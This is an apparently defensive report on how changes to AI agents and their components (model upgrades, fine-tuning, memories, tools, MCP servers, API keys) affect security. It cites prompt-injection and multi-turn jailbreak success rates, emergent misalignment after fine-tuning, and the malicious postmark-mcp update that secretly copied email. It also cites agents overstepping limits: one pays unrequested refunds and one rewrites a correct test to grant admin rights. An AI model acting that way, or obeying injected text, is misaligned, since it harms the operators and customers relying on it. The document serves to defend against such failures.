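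Newer models tend to resist injection better, but not reliably enough to replace a test. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were both exceptions. Across developers, a model's age is an even less reliable guide. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that 41.9 per cent of attacks succeeded against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 33.8 per cent against the much older GPT-4o-mini. An upgrade can also make a model more vulnerable to one kind of attack while improving its resistance to another. Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found it slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

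The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the zero in the last row of the table as a possible turning point, but also notes that OpenAI has admitted injection may never be fully solved. The zero is the result for Opus 5 running with Anthropic's filters inside Anthropic's own product. A company that runs the model in its own harness without those filters should start from the 3.70 per cent figure.

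Postponing an upgrade can also leave a system less secure. When Opus 5 came out, a coding agent kept on Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate per attempt about 12 times higher than one that switched. It is sensible to test a new version soon after release, because switching without testing or waiting for the annual review can leave the more vulnerable model in use.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune its email assistant on thousands of past replies to teach it the house style. The assistant's tools and permissions stay the same, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned, including its resistance to attack.

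Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its safeguards. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, the models complied with harmful requests more often. Deliberately harmful examples did more damage. Training on ten of them cost less than 20 US cents and was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

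Later work found that the damage can extend well beyond the subject of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

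Both studies looked at how a model treats its user, and neither measured whether it obeys instructions in a stranger's email. They give a reason to repeat injection tests after fine-tuning, but they don't estimate how much resistance a model will lose. The email assistant could learn to obey emails along with the house style, because most of its training examples would show staff doing what an email asked.

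Developers also train models further to make them more resistant to prompt injection, with mixed results. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically for this purpose, but attacks in the Gray Swan competition succeeded against it notably more often than against the Claude and GPT models.

### New types of input

A model that accepts images, sound or screenshots can receive an attacker's instructions in those forms. A filter that scans text may miss words that appear only in an image. Models that control a screen are the most exposed, because anything displayed, including advertisements and sidebars, becomes an untrusted source, and the model can click on whatever its user could.

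In the competition, attacks succeeded on average in 4.82 per cent of attempts where agents called tools, 3.13 per cent in screen control and 2.51 per cent in coding. Rates varied widely between models, however. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2 per cent in screen control and 8.9 per cent in tool use. For Opus 4.5, the most resistant model overall, it was 1.1 and 0.6 per cent. A good result with tools is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will perform once the operator lets it use a screen.

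Safeguards also work better in some uses than in others. Anthropic's probes cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by 70 per cent in coding but by only 28 per cent in screen control. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each screen-control scenario, the probes made no statistically significant difference to the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Neither the competition nor Anthropic's injection tests covered audio, so an operator who adds a telephone line to the assistant has no comparable figure for it.

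### Longer context and more autonomy

A longer task gives an attacker more chances, because the agent reads more outside text before a person checks its work. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a successful attack rose from 0.5 per cent with one attempt to 5.5 per cent with 15 for Opus 4.8, and from 3.1 to 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt figure for Opus would be 1 − 0.995¹⁵ = 7.2 per cent. It is lower because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. A single-attempt figure may be adequate for an assistant that reads one email, but not for an agent that visits dozens of pages, several of which the same attacker may control.

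Working longer can also change which instructions the model retains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes a coding model that works over millions of tokens in one task, far more than it can take in at once, by condensing earlier work to make room, a process called compaction. As with the summaries that agents pass to each other, the condensed version may omit one of the operator's rules, or keep a planted instruction without noting that it came from a web page. A test on a ten-minute task is unlikely to reveal either fault.

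Most published measurements cover short tasks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each agent a single turn, which could include several tool calls, and left out attacks that unfold over many turns. When a user attacks a model directly, spreading the attempt over several turns can make it far more effective. VentureBeat cites a test by the security firm Promptfoo in which attempts to get GPT-5.2 to break its rules succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent over several turns. It is uncertain whether the effectiveness of planted text increases as much over many turns, but most of the evidence does not cover agents whose operators have extended their working time from minutes to hours.

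### Updates behind an unchanged name

Whether a hosted model can change silently depends largely on which name the customer's code uses for it. Providers commonly offer a general name, which points to whichever version they currently recommend, and a dated name, which points to one version only. OpenAI's general name "gpt-4o", for instance, pointed first to a version from May 2024 and later to one from August 2024, with no change in the customer's code.

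Choosing the dated name is a form of *pinning*, or fixing a component to an exact approved version. A company can check that a file on its own machines is the approved version by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the content. It can't compute one for a model on someone else's servers, so it has to trust the provider's label.

Even an accurate label may not cover everything that affects security. A provider can adjust filters such as Anthropic's probes, which are separate from the model, without releasing a new version. Anthropic also describes a set-up in which its safety classifiers pass some Opus 5 requests to Opus 4.8. A customer who uses that set-up but has tested only Opus 5 will sometimes be relying on Opus 4.8, which has much weaker results in the table.

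Providers also retire pinned versions eventually. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A company that uses a dated version and knows its retirement date can run the same attacks on the old and new versions before it switches, repeating them enough to detect a difference. Customers who use the general model name may learn of a change only when the assistant behaves differently.

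That work recurs often, even for a customer who stays with one supplier. thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 arrived only six weeks after Opus 4.7. A company that began a two-month review of Opus 4.7 on its release day would have finished after Opus 4.8 went on sale.

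## Can changes that are safe one by one be unsafe together?

A company can test every new model version, tool and instruction before accepting it and still end up with an unsafe system, because two changes that each pass can do harm together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, call this a compositional safety failure. In their simplest example, a bank's assistant follows the rule that members of an authorised group may use the accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the new account, although nobody decided that he should.

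Anyone who read the rules together could work out that Bob has access. Other unsafe combinations show up only when the agent runs. Suppose the operator tells the email assistant to settle customers' problems completely, and a week later gives it a tool that issues refunds. A customer then asks how much a refund would be. With only the new instruction, the assistant works out the amount and tells the customer, and with only the new tool, it probably does the same. With both, it may pay out money that the customer has not requested and no member of staff has approved. Whether it does depends on the model, so somebody has to test the combination.

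Software engineers have studied similar faults in ordinary programs since at least the 1990s, under names such as "feature interaction". Zhang and colleagues looked for them in agents.

### The four-way comparison

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that update their own harness by saving lessons to memory, rewriting their prompts, storing skills and building tools. They took a published method for each and ran all four in one shared harness. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, throughout.

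Each comparison used one request and two updates to different kinds of component, such as a memory and a tool. The researchers ran the request in four configurations:

1. with neither update
2. with the first update only
3. with the second update only
4. with both updates

A comparison was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and could still do its task with either update alone. This rule excluded updates that are dangerous or useless by themselves. The researchers recorded a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates in place. They also examined the agent's tool calls and their effects to confirm that the violation arose only when both updates were active. They fixed the set of comparisons before looking at any joint result, so they could not favour pairs that failed.

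They used three benchmarks, which are collections of test tasks with working tools and explicit safety rules:

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Eligible | Unsafe together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

In every AgentDojo request, the agent had to calculate a refund. Agent Security Bench has ten agents with different jobs, from finance to system administration. The researchers gave each agent one extra tool with serious consequences, such as shutting down a system, and dropped the tasks whose wording might have authorised its use.

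Some failures appeared only when three updates were combined. The researchers ran all eight configurations of each set of three, and counted a set as eligible only if the seven configurations with fewer than three updates were safe and useful. They found 15 failures among 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo (10.9 per cent) and 3 among 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5 per cent). Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible sets, too few to analyse. An operator who had tested every update alone and every pair would have accepted all 18 unsafe combinations.

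### How much the failure rates show

The experiment is good evidence that such failures occur without anyone planting them, but poor evidence of how often they occur in systems companies use. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to estimate this.

The AgentDojo figure comes from a narrow set of tests. The 600 comparisons use 60 versions of one type of request and 11 updates: one to memory, nine to prompts and one to tools. Every comparison pairs the tool update with one of the other ten, so the 22 failures come from at most ten pairs of updates. On Agent-SafetyBench, there were two failures in 11 eligible comparisons, which is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent.

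Agent Security Bench has by far the largest eligible set, but chance could explain some of its failures because a model's responses vary between runs. If an agent with the extra tool misused it in one run out of 70, regardless of any other change, about 1.4 per cent of eligible comparisons would look like compositional failures, close to the 1.5 per cent observed. Inspecting the tool calls makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Running each configuration many times would show whether the second update raises the risk. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 14 per cent observed on AgentDojo.

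The study is also a preprint that tested only one model, which was well behind the best models of 2026. Newer models might handle the same combinations better, but they do misuse harmless stored material. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 35 to 81 per cent of episodes when they had notes from earlier, innocent sessions, and in almost none without them. In one example, an agent correctly repaired out-of-date software tests and noted a general rule to update failing tests. It later rewrote a correct test, and the change gave an unknown role administrator rights. This experiment covers only memory, so it does not measure how often newer models fail when two kinds of update are combined.

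In practice, an agent that improves itself may use a looser acceptance rule than Zhang and colleagues did, keeping any change that helps it do its work. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) followed skills through 100 steps of revision, selecting revisions only by how well the agent did on ordinary tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, but the agents also carried out more unsafe actions when users made harmful requests. Clearer instructions for a procedure help users with harmful aims as well as ordinary users.

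The updates in the four-way comparison did not come from an attacker, but an attacker could deliberately look for bad combinations. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attacker who gives an agent a series of ordinary tasks, from each of which the agent saves a lesson. Each lesson is harmless, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing to reject, but together they make the agent more willing to comply with harmful requests.

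### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose an agent has *a* memories, *b* prompts and skills, and *c* tools. Zhang and colleagues count every combination that takes at most one item of each kind and draws on at least two kinds. For these three kinds, their formula comes to

N = ab + ac + bc + abc

With ten items of each kind, there are 3 × 100 = 300 pairs and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sets of three, or 1,300 combinations in total. If the agent then saves one more memory, that memory can combine with any of the ten prompts and skills, any of the ten tools, or any of the 100 pairs of the two, which adds 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 combinations. Testing each new combination on 50 requests would take 6,000 runs for that one memory.

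The review also takes more work as the system grows. With 20 items of each kind, there are 9,200 combinations, about seven times as many, and each new item adds 440.

Even these totals leave out pairs of items of the same kind, so the formula counts only 300 of the 435 pairs that thirty items form. The omitted pairs include two memories that are harmful together, the weakness that *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* exploits.

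Most combinations are harmless. A customer's preferred language, for example, is unlikely to interact badly with a calculator. But it is hard to know which combinations to test. Testing the whole system after each update, with everything switched on, only partly solves this problem. The harness gives the model a stored memory only when it seems relevant to the request, so a set of test requests may never bring two particular items together. The combination can then occur for the first time months later, when a customer asks a question that involves both.

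### A map of interactions

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a map of the items that might affect one another, and using it to decide when to check the agent's actions. The map is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. Such links can represent failures that need three updates, where every pair among the three is safe. A link is *observed* if the items have already worked together in a real run, and *predicted* otherwise.

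When the operator of the email assistant adds the refund tool, the method works as follows:

1. *Add the new item.* The refund tool goes on the map, and the rest of the map stays as it was.
2. *Search nearby.* The program uses the update's history to find related items, follows the links from them for up to three steps, and proposes combinations that include the new tool.
3. *Filter.* A small language model discards implausible proposals. It might keep the link between the refund tool and the instruction to settle problems completely.
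4. *Watch the agent at work.* While the assistant prepares an action, a monitor notes which items are in play. Once every item in a link is active, a safety checker examines the action before it takes effect and can block it.

The researchers compared this monitor with three alternatives: checking every action, retesting the whole harness after each update (a method called SHE), and retesting selected behaviour (HarnessLens). The table shows the number of unsafe combinations that got through and the range of average delays across the benchmarks.

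| Method | AgentDojo (of 157) | Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 | none |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80–140 |
| Retest whole harness (SHE) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 |
| Retest selected behaviour (HarnessLens) | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 |
| Interaction map | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 |

With the map, checking only 20 to 34 per cent of actions gave results close to those of checking all of them. On AgentDojo, searching three steps from the changed item let two failures through, while searching two steps let four through. Searching four steps caught no more failures than searching three, but raised the share of actions checked from 34 to 48 per cent.

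The results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, because its safety checker applied the same criterion that the benchmark used to score the agent. An operator has no such criterion and must write rules for harms that nobody has yet seen. The experiment therefore tests whether the map triggers a check at the right moment, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a real checker would recognise the harm.

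It is also unclear how much useful work the monitor blocks. With it, agents completed 55 to 63 per cent of tasks, slightly more than when the checker examined every action. But Zhang and colleagues compare these figures only with those for other safety methods and give none for the same agents running unmonitored.

The monitor can miss a dangerous combination if the search does not propose it or the small model discards it. Links must join at least two kinds of component, so two harmful memories would get no link of their own. The map also covers only memory, prompts, skills and tools. Replacing the model, or changing what a credential allows, as happened to thousands of keys for Google's services, adds nothing to the map but may make previously safe links unsafe.

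### The Google API keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. A website that displays a Google map sends one so that Google can bill the right account. The key belongs to a *project*, which groups a customer's Google services, keys and billing.

For more than ten years, Google told developers that these keys were not secret. Its instructions for Maps were to paste the key into the web page, where any visitor can read it. The advice was reasonable because a key identified a project and did not give access to anything private.

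Google then launched the Gemini API, through which programs use its Gemini models, and let it accept the same keys. In February 2026, Joe Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, described the consequences for the security firm Truffle Security. They unfold in three steps:

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it on a website, as Google advises.
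2. Perhaps years later, a colleague switches on Gemini in the same project, for instance to build an internal prototype.
3. The published key now works for Gemini as well, and Google warns neither of them.

Anyone who copied the key from the website could then read files the company had uploaded to Gemini, run up charges on its account or use up its quota. A key was safe if its owner had restricted it to other services, but new keys were unrestricted by default.

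The case has the same structure as the four-way comparison:

| | Gemini off | Gemini on |
|---|---|---|
| No key published | No exposure | Only the company's own programs use Gemini |
| Unrestricted Maps key published | Strangers can see a billing identifier | Strangers can use Gemini and read uploaded files |

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Willison (2026), in a note with the same title, adds that the researchers confirmed access by requesting Gemini's list of models. This test shows that the keys worked, but not how many of the projects had private files to steal.

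Criminals needed no skill to use such a key, but the evidence that they used any comes mostly from victims' own accounts. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) could not confirm any abuse when the flaw became public, though it cites a Reddit user who blamed a stolen key for $82,314.44 in charges over two days, compared with a usual bill of $180 a month. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays later reports, including bills of $10,000 and $1 million.

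### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the flaw on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Leon's team sent examples from Google's own websites, Google classified the problem as a bug on 2 December. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from accessing Gemini, and it promised to correct the underlying design.

On 7 May 2026, Gemini began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused. On 19 June, Google stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini. According to its documentation, Google planned to reject all keys of the old type in September 2026 and replace them with "auth keys", which work only for Gemini by default and act under a specific account's permissions. A key published for a map can then no longer become a Gemini credential when somebody switches on Gemini.

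### What a review of the prototype would have missed

Suppose the company had reviewed its Gemini prototype before switching the service on. A reviewer who looked only at the prototype would have examined the model, the uploaded files and the staff who could use it, and could reasonably have concluded that it was internal. The website's code had not changed, so nobody had a reason to review it again. The earlier finding that the Maps key was harmless was correct when it was made, but only because the project did not yet have Gemini.

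Attack tests on the prototype would not have revealed the weakness, because it did not depend on how a language model responds to hostile text. A runtime monitor in the prototype's harness would also have missed the theft, because the attacker's requests went straight to Google's servers and left no action for the company's software to check.

To find the problem, the reviewer had to check what else shared a project with the new service, and what each existing key would be able to do once Gemini was on. How far a review should reach beyond the changed part depends on the work involved as well as on safety, but here the project's settings contained the answer, so no test runs were needed. Leon advises customers to check their oldest keys first, because developers are most likely to have published those while Google's advice was still sound.

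## What happens when a supplier changes a component after it was approved?

When Google let published Maps keys give access to Gemini, it changed what an approved component could do without any change to its customers' code. Google did not intend harm, but a dishonest supplier can exploit the same gap. In a *rug pull*, a supplier offers a harmless tool, waits until people have approved it, and then changes it without their software prompting them to approve it again. Honest updates also reach users this way, and they are far more common.

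### How a rug pull works

An AI application connects to MCP servers through a *client*. Each server sends the client a *definition* of every tool it offers, made up of the tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, explain that a client may ask the user to approve a tool on first use, but typically does not compare later definitions with the approved one. Their invented example runs in three steps:

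1. *Approval.* A user installs a tool called Daily Wallpaper and lets it use the internet and change the desktop background.
2. *Change.* Weeks later the provider, or somebody who has broken into the provider's server, adds code that searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The name and version number stay the same.
3. *Use.* The client recognises a tool that the user has approved and runs it without asking.

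MCP does little to prevent this, because it does not require servers to prove their identity or show that their content is intact. According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a client's trust in a server is based on the server's web address or its location on the user's disk.

A supplier can rewrite a tool's description, and because the model reads that description, the new text can work like an indirect prompt injection. The supplier can also change the program behind the description, move the server to another address, or accept a new version of a library the program uses. A control that detects one of these changes may miss the others.

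### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send email. In September 2025, it had not published that server on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. A developer with the username phanpak copied Postmark's code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September.

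The package worked properly up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every email to an address at giftshop.club. The security firm Koi noticed the new behaviour and asked the developer to explain it. He did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

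If the email assistant had used this package, the attacker would have received a copy of every reply it sent to a customer. The attack didn't need prompt injection. The model would have called the tool to email the customer, the tool would have sent the email and returned a success message, and nothing in the model's input would have shown that a copy went to the attacker.

The amount of stolen mail is unknown. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth of them were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, 3,000 to 15,000 emails would have been stolen daily. Only the download figure was measured, and Koi sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which fits a package that was available for little more than a week.

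Postmark's *Security Alert* describes an impostor who built up trust over 15 versions, but by The Hacker News' dates those versions appeared within two days, which left little time to do so. A careful first review could have stopped the package before the malicious update, because Postmark's own documentation did not list it. A reviewer who looked only at the code of an early version would have found nothing wrong. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

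### How often components change

The official MCP registry is a public list in which clients can look up servers by name. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked 19,099 registry entries from 30 April to 28 July 2026. At each of 120 observations, Bharti hashed the whole entry and, separately, its description. Within 30 days, at least one field had changed in 11.9 per cent of entries, and the description had changed in 3.3 per cent.

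A calculation from the daily rate gives a much higher figure. On a typical day, 1.465 per cent of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on entries at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8 per cent

This is three times the measured share, because the same entries change repeatedly. Among the servers that Bharti observed at least ten times, three quarters never changed, and the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. About a fifth of all entries had changed after 89 days, although Bharti has fewer independent observations for periods that long. Someone who planned reviews from the daily rate would expect half to be out of date after 47 days.

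New servers change most often. In a group of servers that Bharti tracked from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. An operator who waits a few weeks before approving a new server will probably have fewer changes to review afterwards.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of the same server instead of successive days. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900:

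- 51.1 per cent had changed their description, packages or web addresses between versions
- 40.6 per cent had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed
- 4.2 per cent (370 servers) had moved to a different host under the same registry name

Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions, and even a spelling correction counts. The 370 moves are more serious because an installed client may start sending data to another machine without notifying its user. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

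Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers and compared each server's first version with its latest. Suppliers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1 per cent, a total of 54.6 per cent.

| Study | What could change | Period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Any field of a registry entry | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | The description in a registry entry | 30 days | 3.3% |
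| Kraishan | Description, packages or addresses of servers with several versions | First to latest version, at most about a year | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in a server's first version | First to latest version | 54.6% |

Much of the gap between Bharti's and Kraishan's figures arises because Kraishan's percentage leaves out the 12,743 servers with only one version, which could not have changed between versions. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21 per cent of the whole registry. That is close to Bharti's figure for 89 days, though the two periods differ and Bharti counts changes in more fields.

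Liu and colleagues count tools, and one tool on a server can change without the others changing. Their servers also averaged 18 versions each, so their figure describes actively maintained software over an unspecified period. Bharti's 11.9 per cent is a better starting point for an operator estimating how many approved servers will change next month, who can expect a higher share if the servers are new.

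### Does a change suggest a weakness?

Kraishan also scanned the servers' source code for common security faults. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without. For example, if 7 per cent of the other servers had one, about 18 per cent of the servers with silent changes would have one.

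This correlation does not show that the changes introduced the faults. Kraishan suggests that hurried or careless development produces both. The scanner also raises many false alarms. When Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, only 56 per cent were real. A record of silent changes is therefore a good reason to review a server's code, but not enough reason to reject the server.

Evidence of deliberate attacks is scarce. Kraishan searched for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none among 14,353 servers. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, so it did not check every server, and it would have missed instructions in disguised wording. Still, the result suggests that most changes a reviewer sees will be ordinary maintenance.

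### Changed behaviour behind an unchanged description

The registry does not record tool definitions; Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records. The descriptions Bharti measured each cover a whole server in at most 100 characters, while the model reads separate tool descriptions that the client fetches from the server. A supplier can change those tool descriptions, or the program behind them, without changing the registry entry. Bharti therefore warns against treating the three quarters of servers with unchanged entries as safe.

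A tool's effects can change even when its full definition stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares releases of DBHub, an MCP server for databases. In version 0.22.2, one call altered the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same call in all five trials. A client that compared the definitions would have missed the difference.

The newer version of a component can be the safer one, as with GitHub's MCP server. If a model uses the server to create a code repository without specifying who may see it, version 1.4 requests a private repository, while version 1.3 requests a public one. An operator who reverts to version 1.3 after a fault could therefore publish code that version 1.4 would have kept private.

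A component's behaviour can change even when its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with every server pinned to one version. Seven tools began to answer differently. Three were weather tools with updated content, and one recommended pages of Amazon's documentation. The other three changed their error messages after a reinstallation, because their software accepted a range of versions of one library. They found no evidence of malice.

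### Pinning and asking again

A client can store a hash of each tool's definition when the user approves the tool and check the definition against that hash at every later connection. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes MCP-Scan, a program that pins trusted tools and scans their descriptions for hostile text.

A hash reveals that a definition has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the new one. Bhatt and colleagues set out rules for the client:

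- If the tool is new, ask the user to approve it.
- If the version and the hash both match the approved ones, go ahead.
- If the version matches but the hash does not, record possible tampering and ask again.
- If the version is newer, ask again.
- If the version is older, follow the operator's policy, which may be to allow, warn or block.

The last rule deserves a strict setting, given what an older version of GitHub's server does with the same request.

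For a server that runs on the company's own machines, the operator can also pin the package's files. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line. The operator has to pin the libraries too, or reinstalling can change the program, as it did for three of the tools that Chen and colleagues tested. Customers cannot pin the files on a remote server, just as they cannot for a hosted model. Kraishan recommends that clients also pin the host name and ask for consent when it changes.

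Pinning a component preserves any fault in the version the operator first approved. A company that pins DBHub at 0.22.2, for example, keeps a read-only mode that does not work. The operator therefore needs a way to learn of security fixes and approve them quickly.

The number of approval requests depends on which fields the client hashes. Suppose a company uses 50 servers that change at the registry's average rate. Bharti counted about 2 description changes per 1,000 entries a day, so a client that hashed only descriptions would make about 3 requests a month. A client that hashed every field would make about 22, based on the daily rate of 1.465 per cent. Neither rate measures changes to tool definitions, so the actual number could be different. The control has little value if a user approves the requests without reading them.

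### Signed definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which suppliers sign their tool definitions. A supplier uses its private key to compute a signature from the definition, and the client uses the matching public key, which the supplier publishes, to check that this supplier signed exactly this text. Any change to a definition requires a new version with a new signature, and the user must approve the new version.

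Signatures add proof of origin, which a hash alone cannot give. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have signed the package as Postmark without stealing Postmark's key. But he could have signed it under his own name, and a user who accepted his key would have been no safer, because a signature identifies the supplier but doesn't show whether the tool is harmless.

A supplier can also change its program without changing the signed definition. Bhatt and colleagues address this with an optional hash of the tool's *API contract*, a formal description of the requests the program accepts and the answers it returns. If the contract changes, so does the definition, and the client asks for approval. The hash doesn't detect every change to the program, although they say it makes such changes transparent. An email tool that starts sending hidden copies can accept the same requests and return the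 same answers, so its contract need not change.

The evidence for ETDI is a prototype and a security analysis. How much ETDI helps in practice depends on many suppliers and client developers adopting it, managing keys safely and presenting approvals that users can understand. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is difficult.

### Probing a tool's behaviour

An operator can look for changed behaviour by calling the tool and comparing its answers with earlier ones. ProbeID, the method of Chen and colleagues, does this in three steps:

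1. *Record a reference.* When the operator approves a tool, the program sends it up to 512 test calls and stores the answers. It first removes details that always vary, such as the time.
2. *Repeat a sample.* Before an agent uses the tool, the program repeats some or all of those calls. The choice should be secret, so that a dishonest supplier cannot prepare correct answers for the test alone.
3. *Compare.* If the answers differ by more than a set limit, the program refuses the tool.

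Chen and colleagues tested this on 16 agent tasks, using servers that had both a genuine version and an altered one that returned some wrong values. The check used every stored call.

| Altered servers | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Calls refused | none | 102 |

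The program refused none of the genuine servers. The benchmark's own measure of task success was perfect in every condition, including the one in which 15 tasks had received wrong values, so an operator who watched only whether the agent finished its work would have missed the attack.

The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour, so more calls of the same kind would not have helped. One of these tools stored data between calls, but the test calls requested data that nobody had stored.

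Changes that affect few inputs are also hard to find, because random test calls may miss them. If a change affects one input in twenty, 8 random calls have a 34 per cent chance of including an affected input (1 − 0.95⁸), and 64 calls have a 96 per cent chance. Even then, one affected answer may not be enough to exceed the limit. In a separate test, ProbeID's original limits missed a change of this size on 14 of 22 tools that ran locally, even with all the stored calls. Chen and colleagues worked out stricter limits after seeing these results, and those limits caught such changes. With one of their two ways of comparing answers, however, the stricter limits also rejected every legitimate update they tried that altered a tool's answers.

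Probing can also take a long time. With the more tolerant comparison, ProbeID needed all 512 calls to reject every altered tool that its tests could detect, which can take minutes on a slow remote server. Requiring identical answers cut this to 64 calls, but this works only for tools that always give the same answer to the same call, which 16 of the 59 real tools did not. The operator must also limit the test calls to actions that only read data, or run them in an isolated copy of the system, so that testing the refund tool, for example, does not issue real refunds.

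The table below compares the four technical controls. "Same answers" means the program does something new but replies to the client exactly as before.

| Change after approval | Hash of definition | Hash of package and libraries | Signed definition | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New description | Notices | Notices if the text is in the package | Notices | Misses |
| New local code, different answers | Misses | Notices | Notices only if the API contract changes | Notices if a test call meets the change |
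| New local code, same answers (postmark-mcp) | Misses | Notices | Misses | Misses |
| New remote code, different answers | Misses | Has nothing to check | Notices only if the API contract changes | Notices if a test call meets the change |
| New remote code, same answers | Misses | Has nothing to check | Misses | Misses |

None of these controls would reveal the change in the last row, where a remote email service begins to keep copies of customers' mail. The operator can limit what the service receives, or run the server on the company's own machines, where it can check the package's hash. Some hidden actions also leave traces outside the tool. Koi advised victims of postmark-mcp to search their email logs for copies sent to giftshop.club. A company that routinely checked its logs for unknown recipients could have noticed the theft without knowing anything about the package.

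### Which servers to check again

A company with many servers, or a firm that screens the whole registry, may want to save effort by rechecking only the entries that have changed most often. Bharti tested this by ranking entries on their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, then following them for the rest of the period. Rechecking the top 5 per cent caught only about 20 per cent of the ranked servers that later changed their description. The share falls to about 10 per cent when servers that joined the registry after the ranking are included.

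Past changes help to predict later ones. In a group of older servers, 13.8 per cent of those that had changed their description in the first half of the period did so again in the second, compared with 2.8 per cent of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description. These make up almost exactly the top 5 per cent of the ranking, and there is no information to order the rest by.

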